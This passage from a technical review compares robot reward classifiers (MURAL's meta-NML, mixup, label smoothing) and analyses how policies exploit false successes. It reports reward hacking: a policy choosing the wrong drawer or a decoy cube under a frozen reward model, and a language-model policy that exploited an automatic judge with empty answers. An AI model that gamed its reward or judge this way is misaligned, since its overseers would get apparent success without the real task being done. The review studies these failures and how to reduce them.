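batches, where the brackets mean rounding up, and the queried state gets a weight of 1/M in each. With N = 2,048 and b = 32, M is 67. Over a full pass, the state counts 67 times at a weight of 1/67, which is the same as counting once, so the overall objective doesn't change.

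The paper prints the fraction upside down, as ⌈(b − 1)/N⌉, which equals 1 for these numbers. The queried state would then keep its full weight in all 67 batches, making its total weight 67 times too large. An implementation should use M as given here.

Li and colleagues show the effect of the reweighting on a state labelled as a success in the middle of failures. The loss fell more steadily with the reweighting. Without it, the loss jumped whenever a batch contained the queried state, and adaptation took longer to settle.

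The listed batch size for adaptation in the robot experiments is 64. If the single gradient step uses one such batch, only 63 of the 2,048 examples affect each score, and the score depends partly on which 63 the program draws.

### A kernel that favours nearby states

With only one step to take, the network can't fit the queried state and everything else equally well. Li and colleagues make it concentrate on the neighbourhood of the queried state s by giving each example x the weight

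K(x, s) = exp(−2.3‖x − s‖/λ_dist),

where ‖x − s‖ is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two states. This weight is called a kernel, and it applies both in meta-training and in scoring. Since e^(−2.3) is about 0.1, λ_dist is the distance at which the weight falls to 0.1. At twice that distance it is 0.01.

Unlike the batch reweighting, the kernel changes what the method computes. A simple model shows how. Suppose each refit gives one success rate to the whole neighbourhood of s. Let Ñ be the total weight of the failures and G̃ the total weight of the successes. The derivation of the tabular formula then goes through with weights in place of counts, and the score is

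p = (G̃ + 1)/(Ñ + G̃ + 2).

With λ_dist = 0.25, one visit to a neighbouring position on the track counts as a tenth of a visit to the position itself. The last column is for an object that overshoots the goal.

| Score based on | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats only | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Kernel-weighted examples | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

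The kernel produces a slope towards the goal without relying on the classifier's generalisation. It also handles near repeats, which exact counting treats as new states. The overshoot at 1.2 still scores too high because it is close to the success examples, but the score falls towards 0.5 as the object moves further away. Logistic regression gave the same overshoot 0.97.

This simple model is only a guide to what a network does. The kernel matters here because a single gradient step leaves most examples imperfectly fitted. A network that could fit every label at once would do so however the kernel weighted the examples.

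The kernel width has to suit the task. If the kernel is too narrow, the method goes back to counting near-exact repeats, while too wide a kernel lets failures at the start lower the scores of promising states further on. Li and colleagues tried two to four widths for each task and chose 0.5 for both mazes (which are 8 units across) and for a robot hand, 0.25 for opening a door, 0.6 for pushing a puck and for picking up a ball, and 1 for a four-legged robot.

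### Runtimes

Li and colleagues timed all three kinds of classifier on the same graphics card. The per-state times are averages over 100 states.

| Task | Ordinary, per state | Meta-NML, per state | Exact CNML, per state | Ordinary, per epoch | Meta-NML, per epoch | Exact CNML, per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 0.0004 s | 0.0090 s | 15.2 s | 24 s | 39 s | 4 h 14 min |
| Push a puck | 0.0004 s | 0.0092 s | 20.6 s | 25 s | 44 s | 5 h 44 min |
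| Open a door | 0.0004 s | 0.0094 s | 20.7 s | 20 s | 39 s | 5 h 45 min |
| Pick up a ball | 0.0005 s | 0.0089 s | 20.7 s | 20 s | 41 s | 5 h 45 min |
| Four-legged robot | 0.0004 s | 0.0083 s | 17.3 s | 37 s | 74 s | 4 h 48 min |
| Robot hand | 0.0004 s | 0.0081 s | 17.6 s | 48 s | 70 s | 4 h 53 min |

The epoch times for exact CNML are estimated from the time per state, because running it for a full epoch would be impractically slow. The other epoch times are averages over ten epochs.

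Meta-NML scores a state roughly 1,600 to 2,300 times faster than exact CNML, but still about 20 times slower than an ordinary classifier. Scoring is only part of an epoch, so a whole epoch takes about 1.5 to 2 times as long as with an ordinary classifier. Robohub reports a speed-up of about 400 times, which matches the ratio of epoch times in the mazes.

These times also limit how often the method can update its rewards. A maze epoch with meta-NML takes about 16 seconds longer than an ordinary one, which is enough time to score at most about 1,700 states. That covers the 1,000 new states, but the policy trains on batches of 1,024 past states, and rescoring every batch would take far longer. Most of the rewards in a batch must therefore come from earlier scores, so some states probably keep a high reward for novelty after they have become familiar.

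Meta-training might be faster without the second derivatives that step 4 of MAML uses to work out how a change in θ alters the result of a gradient step. When Finn and colleagues left these out on a standard image test, the network computation ran about 33% faster, and accuracy with one example per class was 48.1%, compared with 48.7% for the full method. Li and colleagues do not report trying this. It would not speed up scoring, which Robohub describes as handling one state at a time instead of in batches. Software that computes separate gradients for many states in parallel could make it faster.

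### How close is one step to the ideal?

Li and colleagues checked the approximation on data from a zigzag maze. They divided the maze into cells and used the tabular formula to calculate the ideal reward for each cell from its visits. Maps of the meta-NML reward after one gradient step looked broadly similar to the ideal, and further steps brought them closer. They report no error figures for this comparison.

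It does measure how far the scores move away from those of an ordinary classifier, averaged over the maze. Most of the change came with the first step, which Li and colleagues take as a reason to stop there. This shows that the starting weights are sensitive, as intended, but the scores could move a long way and still be wrong. In the robot experiments, one step was enough for good performance. (Door opening may be an exception: its settings include a value of 2 where every other task has 1, for an undefined quantity that is presumably the number of steps.)

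Extra steps may not be desirable. The ideal in this test is a pure count, which contains no information about where the goal is, whereas the one-step reward also rose towards the goal. Moving closer to the counts could remove some of that guidance. The improvement presumably also has a limit, since a flexible network refitted without limit gives nearly every new state a probability of 0.5.

### What the approximation gives up

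CNML guarantees the lowest worst-case regret only if each refit is the best fit in the model class. A single gradient step does not guarantee that fit, and Li and colleagues give no bound on the error. The result also depends on the step size, the kernel width and which states are in the meta-training sample. The model may adapt less predictably to states unlike any in that sample, where uncertainty matters most.

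Some evidence suggests that these errors matter. Cho and colleagues blame meta-learned inference for the false uncertainty they saw in explored areas. When they chose practice goals by the CNML score alone, the goals jumped around instead of advancing steadily towards the target. They also name computing time as a weakness of their method.

The same group later dropped meta-learning. In *Diversify & Conquer*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2023) train a network with several outputs, or heads, all of which must classify the known successes and failures correctly. A second term in the loss makes the heads' predictions statistically independent on states drawn at random from the whole state space. A state's score is the average of the heads' outputs. The heads agree near the training data, but in unexplored areas one may output 1 and another 0, which averages to 0.5. Scoring a state takes one forward pass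 and no gradient steps.

This gives the same qualitative behaviour as CNML with much less computation, but it lacks CNML's definition of how uncertain the classifier should be. It also requires random states, which are easy to generate when a state is a few coordinates with known limits. Generating them is hard when states are camera images, since random pixels look nothing like a scene the robot might encounter.

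### Why camera images are awkward

MURAL's kernel causes a similar problem with images. All of its experiments used simulated robots with compact states, from two coordinates in the mazes to 15 numbers for the four-legged robot. For the robot hand, the classifier received only the object's position.

Straight-line distance can mislead even with compact states, because it ignores walls, as mixup's straight-line interpolation did. In the door task, the distance combines the gripper's position with the door's angle in radians, so the choice of units affects which states count as neighbours. Li and colleagues acknowledge that smooth guidance relies on states that are close in distance also being at least roughly close in terms of the robot's movements.

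This does not work well with pixels. A colour image of 48 by 48 pixels, the size Singh and colleagues used in simulation, has 6,912 values, each scaled here to between 0 and 1. If a mug covers a patch of 6 by 6 pixels and differs from the table by 0.3 in each colour, moving it by its own width changes both the old patch and the new one, and the distance between the two images is 0.3 × √216, or about 4.4. If the mug moves five times as far, the distance is still 4.4. A kernel on pixels therefore gives a mug near the coaster no more credit than one on the far side of the table. Brightening the whole image by about 5% also produces a distance of 4.4, so a passing cloud could make a familiar scene seem as new as one in which the mug has moved.

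An obvious remedy is to measure distance between compressed versions of the images, such as those R3L used in simulation. For this to work, the compression would have to keep the mug's position and discard the lighting. It would also have to stay fixed or change slowly, because every change alters which past failures count as neighbours. Li and colleagues leave real-world tasks to future work.

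## Does MURAL explore better than a mixup-regularised classifier?

Li and colleagues tested MURAL against VICE and several other methods on seven simulated tasks, and MURAL learned faster than VICE. They describe the VICE baseline as an ordinary maximum-likelihood classifier, but the settings in their appendix show that it used mixup in five of the tasks. Those five tasks therefore compare MURAL directly with a mixup-regularised classifier, although the paper doesn't present them that way.

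### The tasks and the competing methods

VICE received the same 150 success examples per task as MURAL, and every method ran with five random seeds. Distances in the table are in each simulator's own units.

| Task | What the classifier sees | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag maze | Robot's position (2 numbers) | Within 0.5 of the goal by maze distance |
| Spiral maze | Robot's position (2 numbers) | Within 0.5 of the goal by maze distance |
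| Push a puck | Positions of gripper and puck (5 numbers) | Puck within 0.05 of its target |
| Pick up a ball | Positions of gripper and ball, and the gripper's tightness (7 numbers) | Ball within 0.06 of a point high above the table |
| Open a door | Gripper's position and the door's angle (4 numbers) | Door within 0.035 radians, or 2 degrees, of its target |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Positions of body and joints (15 numbers) | Within 5 of the goal by maze distance |
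| Robot hand moving an object | Object's position only | Object within 0.06 of its target |

The three arm tasks (puck, ball and door) come from Singh and colleagues' work on VICE-RAQ, with coordinates in place of camera images.

Simple rewards fail on these tasks for different reasons. In the spiral maze, a robot on the wrong side of the inner wall is close to the goal in a straight line but still has a long way to travel. In the ball task, a robot moving at random almost never lifts the ball, so a sparse reward gives it little to learn from.

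MURAL competed with these methods:

- VICE.
- VICE with a novelty bonus. In the two mazes and the four-legged robot's task, the bonus came from visit counts. In the arm and hand tasks it came from random network distillation, which trains one network to copy the outputs of another with random weights. Large copying errors suggest that a state is new.
- Two methods that explore without regard to the task, one based on curiosity and the other on estimates of how densely the policy has covered each region.
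- Dynamical distance learning, which estimates how many steps the policy needs to reach the goal and rewards it for being fewer steps away. Li and colleagues gave this method the true goal state.
- Soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm inside MURAL, with two hand-written rewards. One was sparse, and the other rose as the straight-line distance to the goal fell.

The paper plots success rates during training but gives no table of final values. In the caption, Li and colleagues state that MURAL outperformed the earlier goal-reaching and exploration methods on all seven tasks. In the main text, they claim only that its final performance was often better than that of most earlier methods. MURAL also matched or beat the straight-line distance reward.

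They also plotted each method's distance from the goal. By that measure, several other methods seemed to make steady progress, but their success rates show that they often got close and then got stuck.

### How much regularisation did VICE have?

Li and colleagues tuned the methods separately for each task and marked their final choices in bold. For VICE, they tried both mixup with α = 1 and no mixup, which the tables list as α = 0.

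| Task | Mixup α | Weight decay | Source of the novelty bonus, when VICE had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag maze | 1 | 0.005 | Visit counts |
| Spiral maze | 1 | 0.005 | Visit counts |
| Four-legged robot | 1 | 0.005 | Visit counts |
| Push a puck | 1 | 0 | Random network distillation |
| Pick up a ball | 1 | 0 | Random network distillation |
| Open a door | 0 | 0 | Random network distillation |
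| Robot hand | 0 | 0.005 | Random network distillation |

In the door and hand tasks, MURAL was compared with a classifier that didn't use mixup. Li and colleagues had also tried mixup in those tasks, so the version without it presumably did at least as well in tuning. If so, MURAL beat the better version of the classifier in every task.

The tuning doesn't seem to have favoured MURAL. If Li and colleagues tried every combination in their tables, they tested VICE with 12 settings for each task and MURAL with between 4 and 12. But they left out several options that might have helped VICE, such as other values of α, spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty that *REBOOT* later added.

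Besides using CNML where the VICE baseline uses mixup, MURAL has a distance kernel tuned for each task. VICE has no equivalent, and no experiment runs MURAL without the kernel. The kernel can create a slope towards the goal by itself, as it did on the track, so some of MURAL's advantage may come from the kernel's tuned distance scale. The kernel-weighted counting formula, without a neural network, would have been a good extra baseline.

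The form of the reward may differ too. MURAL uses the probability p as its reward, while Li and colleagues give log p as the reward in earlier classifier methods. They don't say whether their VICE baseline used p or log p.

### A different pattern from VICE-RAQ

Singh and colleagues had found that mixup greatly helped door opening and picking but slightly hurt pushing. The tuned settings here match that finding only for picking, since they use mixup for picking and pushing but not for door opening.

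The inputs probably explain part of the disagreement. Singh and colleagues trained their classifier on images, which give a network many ways to tell ten success images from everything else. In Li and colleagues' door task, the input is only four numbers, including the door's angle. With so few inputs, the classifier's output may have a usable slope without mixup. The target is also narrow, at 2 degrees either side, so a smoother classifier might give similar scores to a door that is nearly open far enough and one that is.

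This pattern is weak evidence, though. The tables show which setting did best in each task but not by how much, and with a few seeds a small difference could easily be noise.

### Why mixup can lead into a dead end

In a Robohub article, the MURAL researchers blame mixup and weight decay for a failure in the zigzag maze. A regularised classifier gives fairly high rewards to states just across a wall from the goal, because they are close to it in a straight line. The policy goes there and never explores beyond the last wall.

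VICE's automatic negatives correct this only in part, as a variation on the track shows. Put a wall between positions 0.8 and 1, so that 0.8 is a dead end and the only way to the goal is through a side passage. The policy makes a share f of its visits at 0.8 and the rest at 0. With α = 1 and equal numbers of successes and failures in each batch, two kinds of blend land at a position x between the start and the dead end:

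- blends of the start and the goal, with the label x
- blends of the start and the dead end, with the label 0.

Blends of the second kind are f times as common as the first. They also cover a stretch only 0.8 long, which makes them 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as dense. The average label, and so the ideal output, is

p(x) = x / (1 + 1.25f).

The table compares this with the CNML score from the tabular formula, for a policy that has made 100 visits in total.

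| Visits to the dead end | Mixup, just short of the dead end | CNML, at the dead end | CNML, in the unvisited side passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

However much time the policy spends at the dead end, the output just short of it stays above 0.35 and still rises towards the wall. At the dead end itself, at 0.8, the failure labels pull the output down, so a real network's reward would probably peak a little before that point, but the policy would still be rewarded for staying in the area. Mixup provides no labels in the side passage, so the policy isn't reliably rewarded for going there. Under CNML, the dead end's score soon falls almost to zero, while the side passage keeps its score of 0.5.

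Li and colleagues' maps of visited states fit this account. VICE's policy headed for places that were close to the success examples in straight-line distance and got stuck, while MURAL's policy found its way around the walls. But VICE had weight decay as well as mixup in both mazes, so we can't tell from the maps which of the two made it get stuck.

The maps of the reward itself are less helpful for comparing MURAL with a mixup-regularised classifier. According to Li and colleagues' slides, the regularised classifier with the misleading peaks used weight decay and early stopping, not mixup. Another set of maps shows the ball task at several heights above the table. MURAL's reward rose smoothly towards the average position of the ball in the success examples, including at heights the robot had never reached, while the maximum-likelihood classifier had a sharp boundary. The VICE baseline used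 mixup in this task, but the maps' caption doesn't specify whether the maximum-likelihood classifier did too.

### Separating novelty from shaping

MURAL's reward combines a novelty bonus with a slope towards the success examples, and several experiments help to separate the two.

The most informative baseline is VICE with exact visit counts, which Li and colleagues ran in the two mazes. It combined a mixup classifier with a perfect measure of novelty, and tuning set its weight decay to zero. MURAL still did better, so its gain can't come only from adding a novelty bonus.

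When tuning this baseline, Li and colleagues tried multiplying the classifier's reward by 0.25, 0.5 or 1 before adding the bonus. They chose 0.25, the smallest weight, for both mazes and the four-legged robot. The mixup reward may have been pulling the policy into dead ends, so that the bonus worked better with less of it. Or the two rewards may just have had different natural scales.

In one ablation, Li and colleagues removed the success examples from MURAL's classifier. The data set then contained only visited states, all labelled 0, so the classifier's score could measure little besides novelty. They added this score to the reward from an ordinary classifier trained with the success examples. The policy still received information about both novelty and success, but it performed poorly. Apparently the success examples are more useful inside the CNML calculation than in a separate reward.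 The two rewards might also have needed rebalancing, and the paper doesn't mention tuning their relative weight.

Li and colleagues also cite the policy's coverage as evidence of directed exploration. By the time MURAL converged, it had visited only about 70% of the state space, mostly staying out of areas that didn't bring it closer to the success examples. This is weak evidence by itself, because a winding corridor forces any successful policy through much of the maze, and the published comparison is with VICE rather than a policy that seeks only novelty.

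Li and colleagues' cleanest test of novelty alone used a scrambled maze. They divided the zigzag maze into a 16 by 16 grid and shuffled the coordinates, so that two cells with similar coordinates could be far apart in the maze. Closeness to the success examples then carried no information about the route. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, while VICE did much worse than before and failed to solve it. However, MURAL was more effective in the original maze, where similar coordinates meant nearby places.

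Novelty alone was therefore enough to reach the goal most of the time in a world of 256 cells, and shaping made learning more effective. Shaping would probably matter more in larger state spaces. In the ball task, the state has seven numbers and a policy can't visit every configuration even once, so learning depends much more on the slope towards the success examples.

A final maze tested what happens when the success examples are incomplete. The robot started in the middle, with five success examples at the far left. Five regions on the right, closer to the start, had a true reward that the examples didn't show. MURAL first headed left, kept exploring in both directions, found the hidden rewards and then concentrated on them. VICE went left and got stuck near the bottom corner. Soft actor-critic with the sparse reward generally found nothing.

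### Limits of the experiments

Mixup has already worked on real robots with camera images, the setting where roboticists most often need a learned reward. So far, MURAL's advantage over mixup applies only to simulated tasks with compact states.

The hand task also made exploration easier by giving the classifier only the object's position, while the policy received the full state. The hand therefore had to move the object to reach a state the classifier would treat as new. If the classifier had received the joint positions too, the hand could have earned novelty rewards by moving its fingers into new poses without touching anything. VICE had the same restriction, so its comparison with MURAL is fair.

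Li and colleagues did not include a label-smoothing baseline, although smoothing alone would probably have made little difference in the mazes. They also describe MURAL's rewards as calibrated without measuring calibration. The maps show that the rewards have a useful shape, but not whether a score of 0.3 corresponds to any particular chance of success.

### OUTPACE: choosing practice goals with meta-NML

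Cho and colleagues, at another university, call their method for choosing practice goals OUTPACE. It takes each goal from the states the robot has already visited and rewards the policy for getting there in few steps, so the meta-NML score is never the reward itself. In simplified form, it picks the states with the lowest value of

−log p(s) − L·f(s),

where p(s) is the meta-NML probability of success, f(s) is a learned estimate that rises with the number of steps from the start, and L sets how much that estimate counts.

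Cho and colleagues tested OUTPACE on three mazes, a four-legged robot and two tasks in which an arm moves a peg. OUTPACE was the only one of eight methods whose practice goals moved consistently from the start towards the desired outcome. MURAL was not among the other seven, so the result shows that meta-NML can be useful in a larger system, but not how MURAL's reward compares with the alternatives.

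The ablations are more informative about meta-NML itself. They show that the method needed both the meta-NML score and the step estimate to choose practice goals. The goals jumped around when the score alone chose them, as described earlier, and using only the step estimate caused trouble in most of the tasks because the goals could get stuck in one area.

Small batches probably didn't cause the numerical errors behind those jumps. OUTPACE's settings list a batch of 2,048 examples for the gradient step, the same size as the whole sample, compared with 64 in MURAL. OUTPACE's published algorithm lacks MURAL's distance kernel. That may partly explain the errors, but none of these experiments tested it.

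OUTPACE also gives some independent support for separating novelty from shaping. Cho and colleagues varied the extra weight given to states that scored above 0.5. With less weight, the robot still explored most of the reachable space but had trouble covering the area close to the desired outcome. Uncertainty led the robot to the edge of the space it had explored, and the success examples helped it reach the desired outcome from there.

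### Replacing meta-NML

In *Diversify & Conquer*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2023) tested their many-headed replacement for meta-NML on six simulated tasks, each with two to four separate goals, and it outperformed OUTPACE. This isn't much evidence against CNML, because they trace OUTPACE's failure to its step estimate. Once the robot had travelled far in one direction, OUTPACE kept setting goals there and neglected other directions.

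One of Cho, Lee and Kim's ablations comes closer to testing MURAL's basic idea. The new classifier's score, which behaves much like CNML's, also serves as the policy's reward. Performance fell in environments with complicated layouts when they kept this reward but removed the practice goals, and in environments with complicated dynamics when they kept the practice goals but used a sparse reward.

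So a reward that accounts for uncertainty may not be enough by itself in a long maze. MURAL did solve a spiral maze without practice goals, but that maze was 8 by 8 units with one goal, compared with 28 by 36 units and two goals here. The units may not be equivalent, and a different classifier produced the scores, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### What later robot systems use

Two later systems for real robots, *REBOOT* and Sharma and colleagues' MEDAL++, both from 2023, kept VICE with mixup. The SERL software by Luo and colleagues supports hand-written rewards, classifiers trained on collected examples, and VICE, but its description lists no CNML option. Mixup is much easier to add than meta-NML, so convenience may have influenced these choices as much as performance did.

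Related methods are still used outside reinforcement learning. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes the single-layer version of CNML among its methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It uses the regret to flag predictions that may be unreliable, so it doesn't test whether the normalised probability makes a good reward.

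Exploration from success examples also remained a problem after MURAL. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) describes this kind of learning as inefficient because an example of a finished task, such as a picture of a loaded dishwasher, doesn't show the steps leading to it. Its method adds examples of simpler auxiliary tasks, which the robot practises on a schedule. This takes more human effort than MURAL, but it gives the robot information about intermediate steps that neither mixup nor CNML can extract from the final result alone.

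## Which of these methods stops a policy from exploiting false successes?

A reward that encourages the policy to visit unfamiliar states will often reward failures, because most unfamiliar states are failures. None of the three methods prevents this by itself. Most of the protection comes from retraining the classifier on the states the policy reaches, although the methods affect how large a false reward is and how easily the policy finds it.

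### Why false successes do more harm than missed ones

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared the effects of false positives and false negatives on a simulated arm that had to move its gripper to a target point. The true reward was positive close to the target and negative everywhere else. In some runs they randomly turned negative rewards into positive ones with a fixed probability, and in others they turned positive rewards into negative ones. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as false positives became more common. The learning curves come from only two random seeds, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

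Lin and colleagues explain that a false positive encourages the policy to keep returning to a failure. After a false negative, the policy loses the reward for one success but can still learn from the others.

Randomly flipping rewards only partly tests this explanation. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1, flipping 30% of the failures raises their average reward to −0.4, while flipping 30% of the successes lowers theirs to 0.4. Both shrink the gap between success and failure from 2 to 1.4 and leave the best policy unchanged. False positives probably did more damage because an untrained arm mostly fails, so they added noise to most of its rewards. A classifier's errors are more harmful than random flips because it gives the same state the same wrong score every time, so the policy can keep returning to a state wrongly scored as a success.

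In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of repeatable error in games and grid worlds rather than on robots. One version of the reward missed some of the correct places. Another rewarded every correct place but also gave a small, one-off reward of 0.1 at certain wrong ones. The wrong rewards did more harm than the missing ones.

Language-model training shows a similar difference between random and repeatable errors. In one experiment reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), flipping the reward on up to 40% of the questions only weakened or delayed learning for some models, though another model collapsed at 30%. In another experiment, the policy found an error in an automatic judge, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. Empty answers made up 88% of the judge's false positives. According to the review, a policy can exploit a repeatable false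 positive if it can reach the trigger.

False negatives can also do harm. Lin and colleagues proposed a reward that has no false positives because it is positive only when the camera image exactly matches a goal image. To make such a rare reward usable, they relabelled past attempts, treating the image the robot reached as the goal. On a simulated rope-pushing task, only this method and the true reward reached reasonable accuracy. But on a real arm, a version without their measures for reducing false negatives eventually diverged.

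### The methods side by side

The table below compares the methods' outputs on the track from earlier sections. The maximum-likelihood and smoothing columns assume a flexible network with a sharp boundary somewhere in the gap between 0.25 and 1. The mixup column gives the ideal output for α = 1, as a smooth network would fit it, and the CNML column uses the tabular formula.

| | Maximum likelihood | Label smoothing | Mixup | CNML |
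|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Score at 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Score at 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Score at 0.75 | 0 or 1 | 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Score at 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| What sets the score at an unvisited position | Where the network puts its boundary | Where the network puts its boundary | Straight lines between examples | How easily a refitted model accepts each label |
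| Score at 0.75 after eight visits, with retraining | 0 | 0.10 | About 0.6 | 0.10 |
| Score at 0.75 after eight visits, with a frozen classifier | 0 or 1 | 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

All of these values are calculated, and real networks will differ. In these calculations, an ideal maximum-likelihood classifier corrects a false success faster than CNML does. Its score drops to 0 after a single visit, whereas the CNML score falls to 0.33 after one visit and 0.1 after eight. However, the maximum-likelihood error can be as large as 1 until the policy visits the position, and the next position along may have the same error.

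Mixup is the slowest to correct the error. It keeps blending the start and the goal to produce examples around 0.75 with labels near 0.75, and eight failures do little to outweigh them.

### Retrained and frozen classifiers

Under the tabular formula, a state that never appears among the success examples scores 1/(N + 2) after N visits. If the program updates the score after every visit, the total reward from N visits is

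1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

This sum grows without limit, but only logarithmically. With a frozen classifier the reward stays at 0.5, so the total is N/2.

| Visits | Score with retraining | Total reward with retraining | Total reward with a frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.5 | 500 |

A CNML classifier corrects false successes only if the states the policy visits are continually added to its training data. A frozen CNML classifier is a poor choice of reward because it gives a reward of 0.5 per step indefinitely for any failure missing from its training set.

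Even with retraining, Li and colleagues' system, MURAL, corrects false successes more slowly than the formula suggests. It scores states against a sample of 1,024 visited states, drawn from a store that can hold 500,000. To appear eight times in that sample, a state must make up about 0.8% of the store. Once the store holds 100,000 states, that takes roughly 780 visits instead of eight. MURAL's distance kernel also counts nearby visits, which should speed up the correction, but nobody has measured by how much.

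Fu and colleagues' experiments, described in the opening section, are still the best measurements of retraining itself. A retrained classifier brought two robots far closer to their goals than a fixed one did, but we cannot tell from final distance how much of the gain came from removing false successes and how much from better guidance. Retraining is also not always enough. In Li and colleagues' mazes, VICE retrained its classifier throughout, but its policy still got stuck behind walls near the goal.

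Many recent robot rewards come from large pretrained models that stay frozen. Huang and colleagues doubt that retraining a large model during reinforcement learning is practical, because it takes so much computation. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and finds that, generally, the less effort a score takes to produce and the more often it is given, the less a high value can be trusted. Reinforcement learning needs frequent scores that take little effort to produce.

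### How policies exploit frozen rewards

The clearest recent measurements come from Luo and colleagues' CriticHack experiments, which also explain when exploitation happens. Their theory covers training with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. If r is the reward for an attempt and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each attempt by a factor proportional to

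exp(r/β).

Under light training, a type of outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds that of the attempts it competes with, whether or not it scores higher than success.

In the drawer task, the Robometer reward model gave an average score of 0.61 to attempts that opened the wrong drawer and 0.64 to real successes. The average over all attempts was only 0.32 because most achieved little. Training replaced these weak attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

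In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube that sat next to a similar decoy. In one arrangement, Robometer scored stacks of the decoy at 0.67 and correct stacks at 0.55, and training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts. With the cubes' positions swapped, training eliminated wrong stacks. Luo and colleagues checked the rule in nine sets of training runs, and its predictions were correct each time. They had made seven of them before training.

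The remedy was to change the reward model's input. After each simulated attempt, the simulator put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place and rendered the images again for the reward model to score. In the arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, this eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. The method needs a simulator that can move objects back, but the resulting policies also opened the wrong drawer less often on a real arm.

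*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on a nut-assembly task using only scores from a general vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

None of these experiments used mixup, label smoothing or CNML, so the claims below about how each method would respond are based on mathematical argument.

### Smoothing makes a false reward smaller

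On the track, label smoothing gave false and real successes the same score of 0.9, so the policy had as much incentive to pursue a false one as a real one.

If smoothing changed Robometer's scores as it changes an ideal output, from p to 0.1 + 0.8p, the wrong-drawer score would fall from 0.61 to 0.59 and the overall average would rise from 0.32 to 0.36. Wrong-drawer failures would still score above average, so by the rule from CriticHack they would still become more common. Inside the exponential, multiplying the reward by 0.8 has the same effect as making the penalty β 25% stronger, and the added 0.1 has no effect. When the reward is the probability itself, smoothing therefore amounts to gentler training, which Luo and colleagues found only slows the growth of wrong-object failures.

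The cap is more useful when the policy's reward is the logit or −log(1 − p), because a single false score can then be extreme. It limits how much one mistake can distort a policy update, but the policy is still rewarded for returning to the mistake.

### Mixup can lead the policy to a lookalike

Suppose a robot has to push a mug onto a dark coaster, and the classifier receives the mug's position x and the darkness c of the surface beneath it. The mug starts on a pale table, where x = 0 and c = 0. On the coaster, x = 1 and c = 1. Every blend of these two examples has x = c and a label equal to that value.

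The blends don't determine whether success depends on x or c, because p = x, p = c and p = (x + c)/2 all fit them perfectly. If a dark placemat lies at x = 0.2, a mug on it has c = 1, and the three functions score it 0.2, 1 and 0.6. If the network has learned the average, the reward rises as the mug slides onto the placemat, so the policy can follow the increasing reward to the wrong place.

An ordinary classifier might also wrongly score the mug on the placemat as a success, but with a sharp boundary the policy would have to find that state by chance. Mixup makes both the goal and its lookalikes easier to find. Once the policy puts the mug on the placemat, VICE uses that state as a negative example, which forces the network to rely more on position.

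CNML would not reliably stop the policy from exploiting the placemat either. If the refitted models can easily give the placemat either label, its score is 0.5. If the input contained only c, the placemat and the coaster would look identical to the classifier, so no method could separate the false success from the real one, and retraining would lower the score of both.

### How much reward should an unfamiliar state get?

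An unfamiliar state should score higher than familiar failures to encourage exploration, but well below a real success to protect against exploitation. CNML meets both conditions by giving an unfamiliar state 0.5, compared with 0.1 for a familiar failure and 0.9 for the goal.

A policy may keep exploiting a false success that gives less reward than the goal if the goal is hard to reach. Suppose the policy can stay at a false success for a reward of 0.5 per step, or try for a goal that gives 0.9. Ignoring travel time, and assuming that a failed attempt earns nothing, trying for the goal gives more reward on average only if it succeeds more than 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of the time. A policy that has never reached the goal is unlikely to manage that. If the false success gave only 0.1, a success rate of 11% would be enough. Retraining eases the problem by lowering the reward for staying at the false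 success.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, starting from random actions, with a frozen model's estimate of progress as the only reward. For each task, they compared the model's estimate of success (perceived success) with the robot's true success. Rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed mainly through exploitation, with high perceived success and low true success. Failures with SOLE-R1, a model they trained for this purpose, were more often due to scores that were too low or too flat to learn from.

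They also reviewed 100 attempts by hand. In 42% of GPT-5's failures, the main error was seeing a success that had not happened, compared with 9% of SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1 more often missed real progress, such as a brief contact or a latch releasing. This was the main error in 34% of its failures and 14% of GPT-5's. When the state of an object was unclear, SOLE-R1 tended to give a low score. Schroeder and colleagues note that this reduces exploitation but can leave near misses unrewarded, even though the robot needs them as steps towards success.

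SOLE-R1 still reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini 3 Pro. So a reward can improve on both counts if the model gets better at distinguishing progress from failure. Mixup, label smoothing and CNML add no information that would help with this, and can only change how the classifier behaves without it.

Another option is to combine a cautious reward for success with a separate bonus for novelty. Huang and colleagues tested this in three games that also had a sparse true reward. The agent receives their cautious reward once, when confidence passes a high threshold, and the reward is smaller for instructions that seem to succeed suspiciously often.

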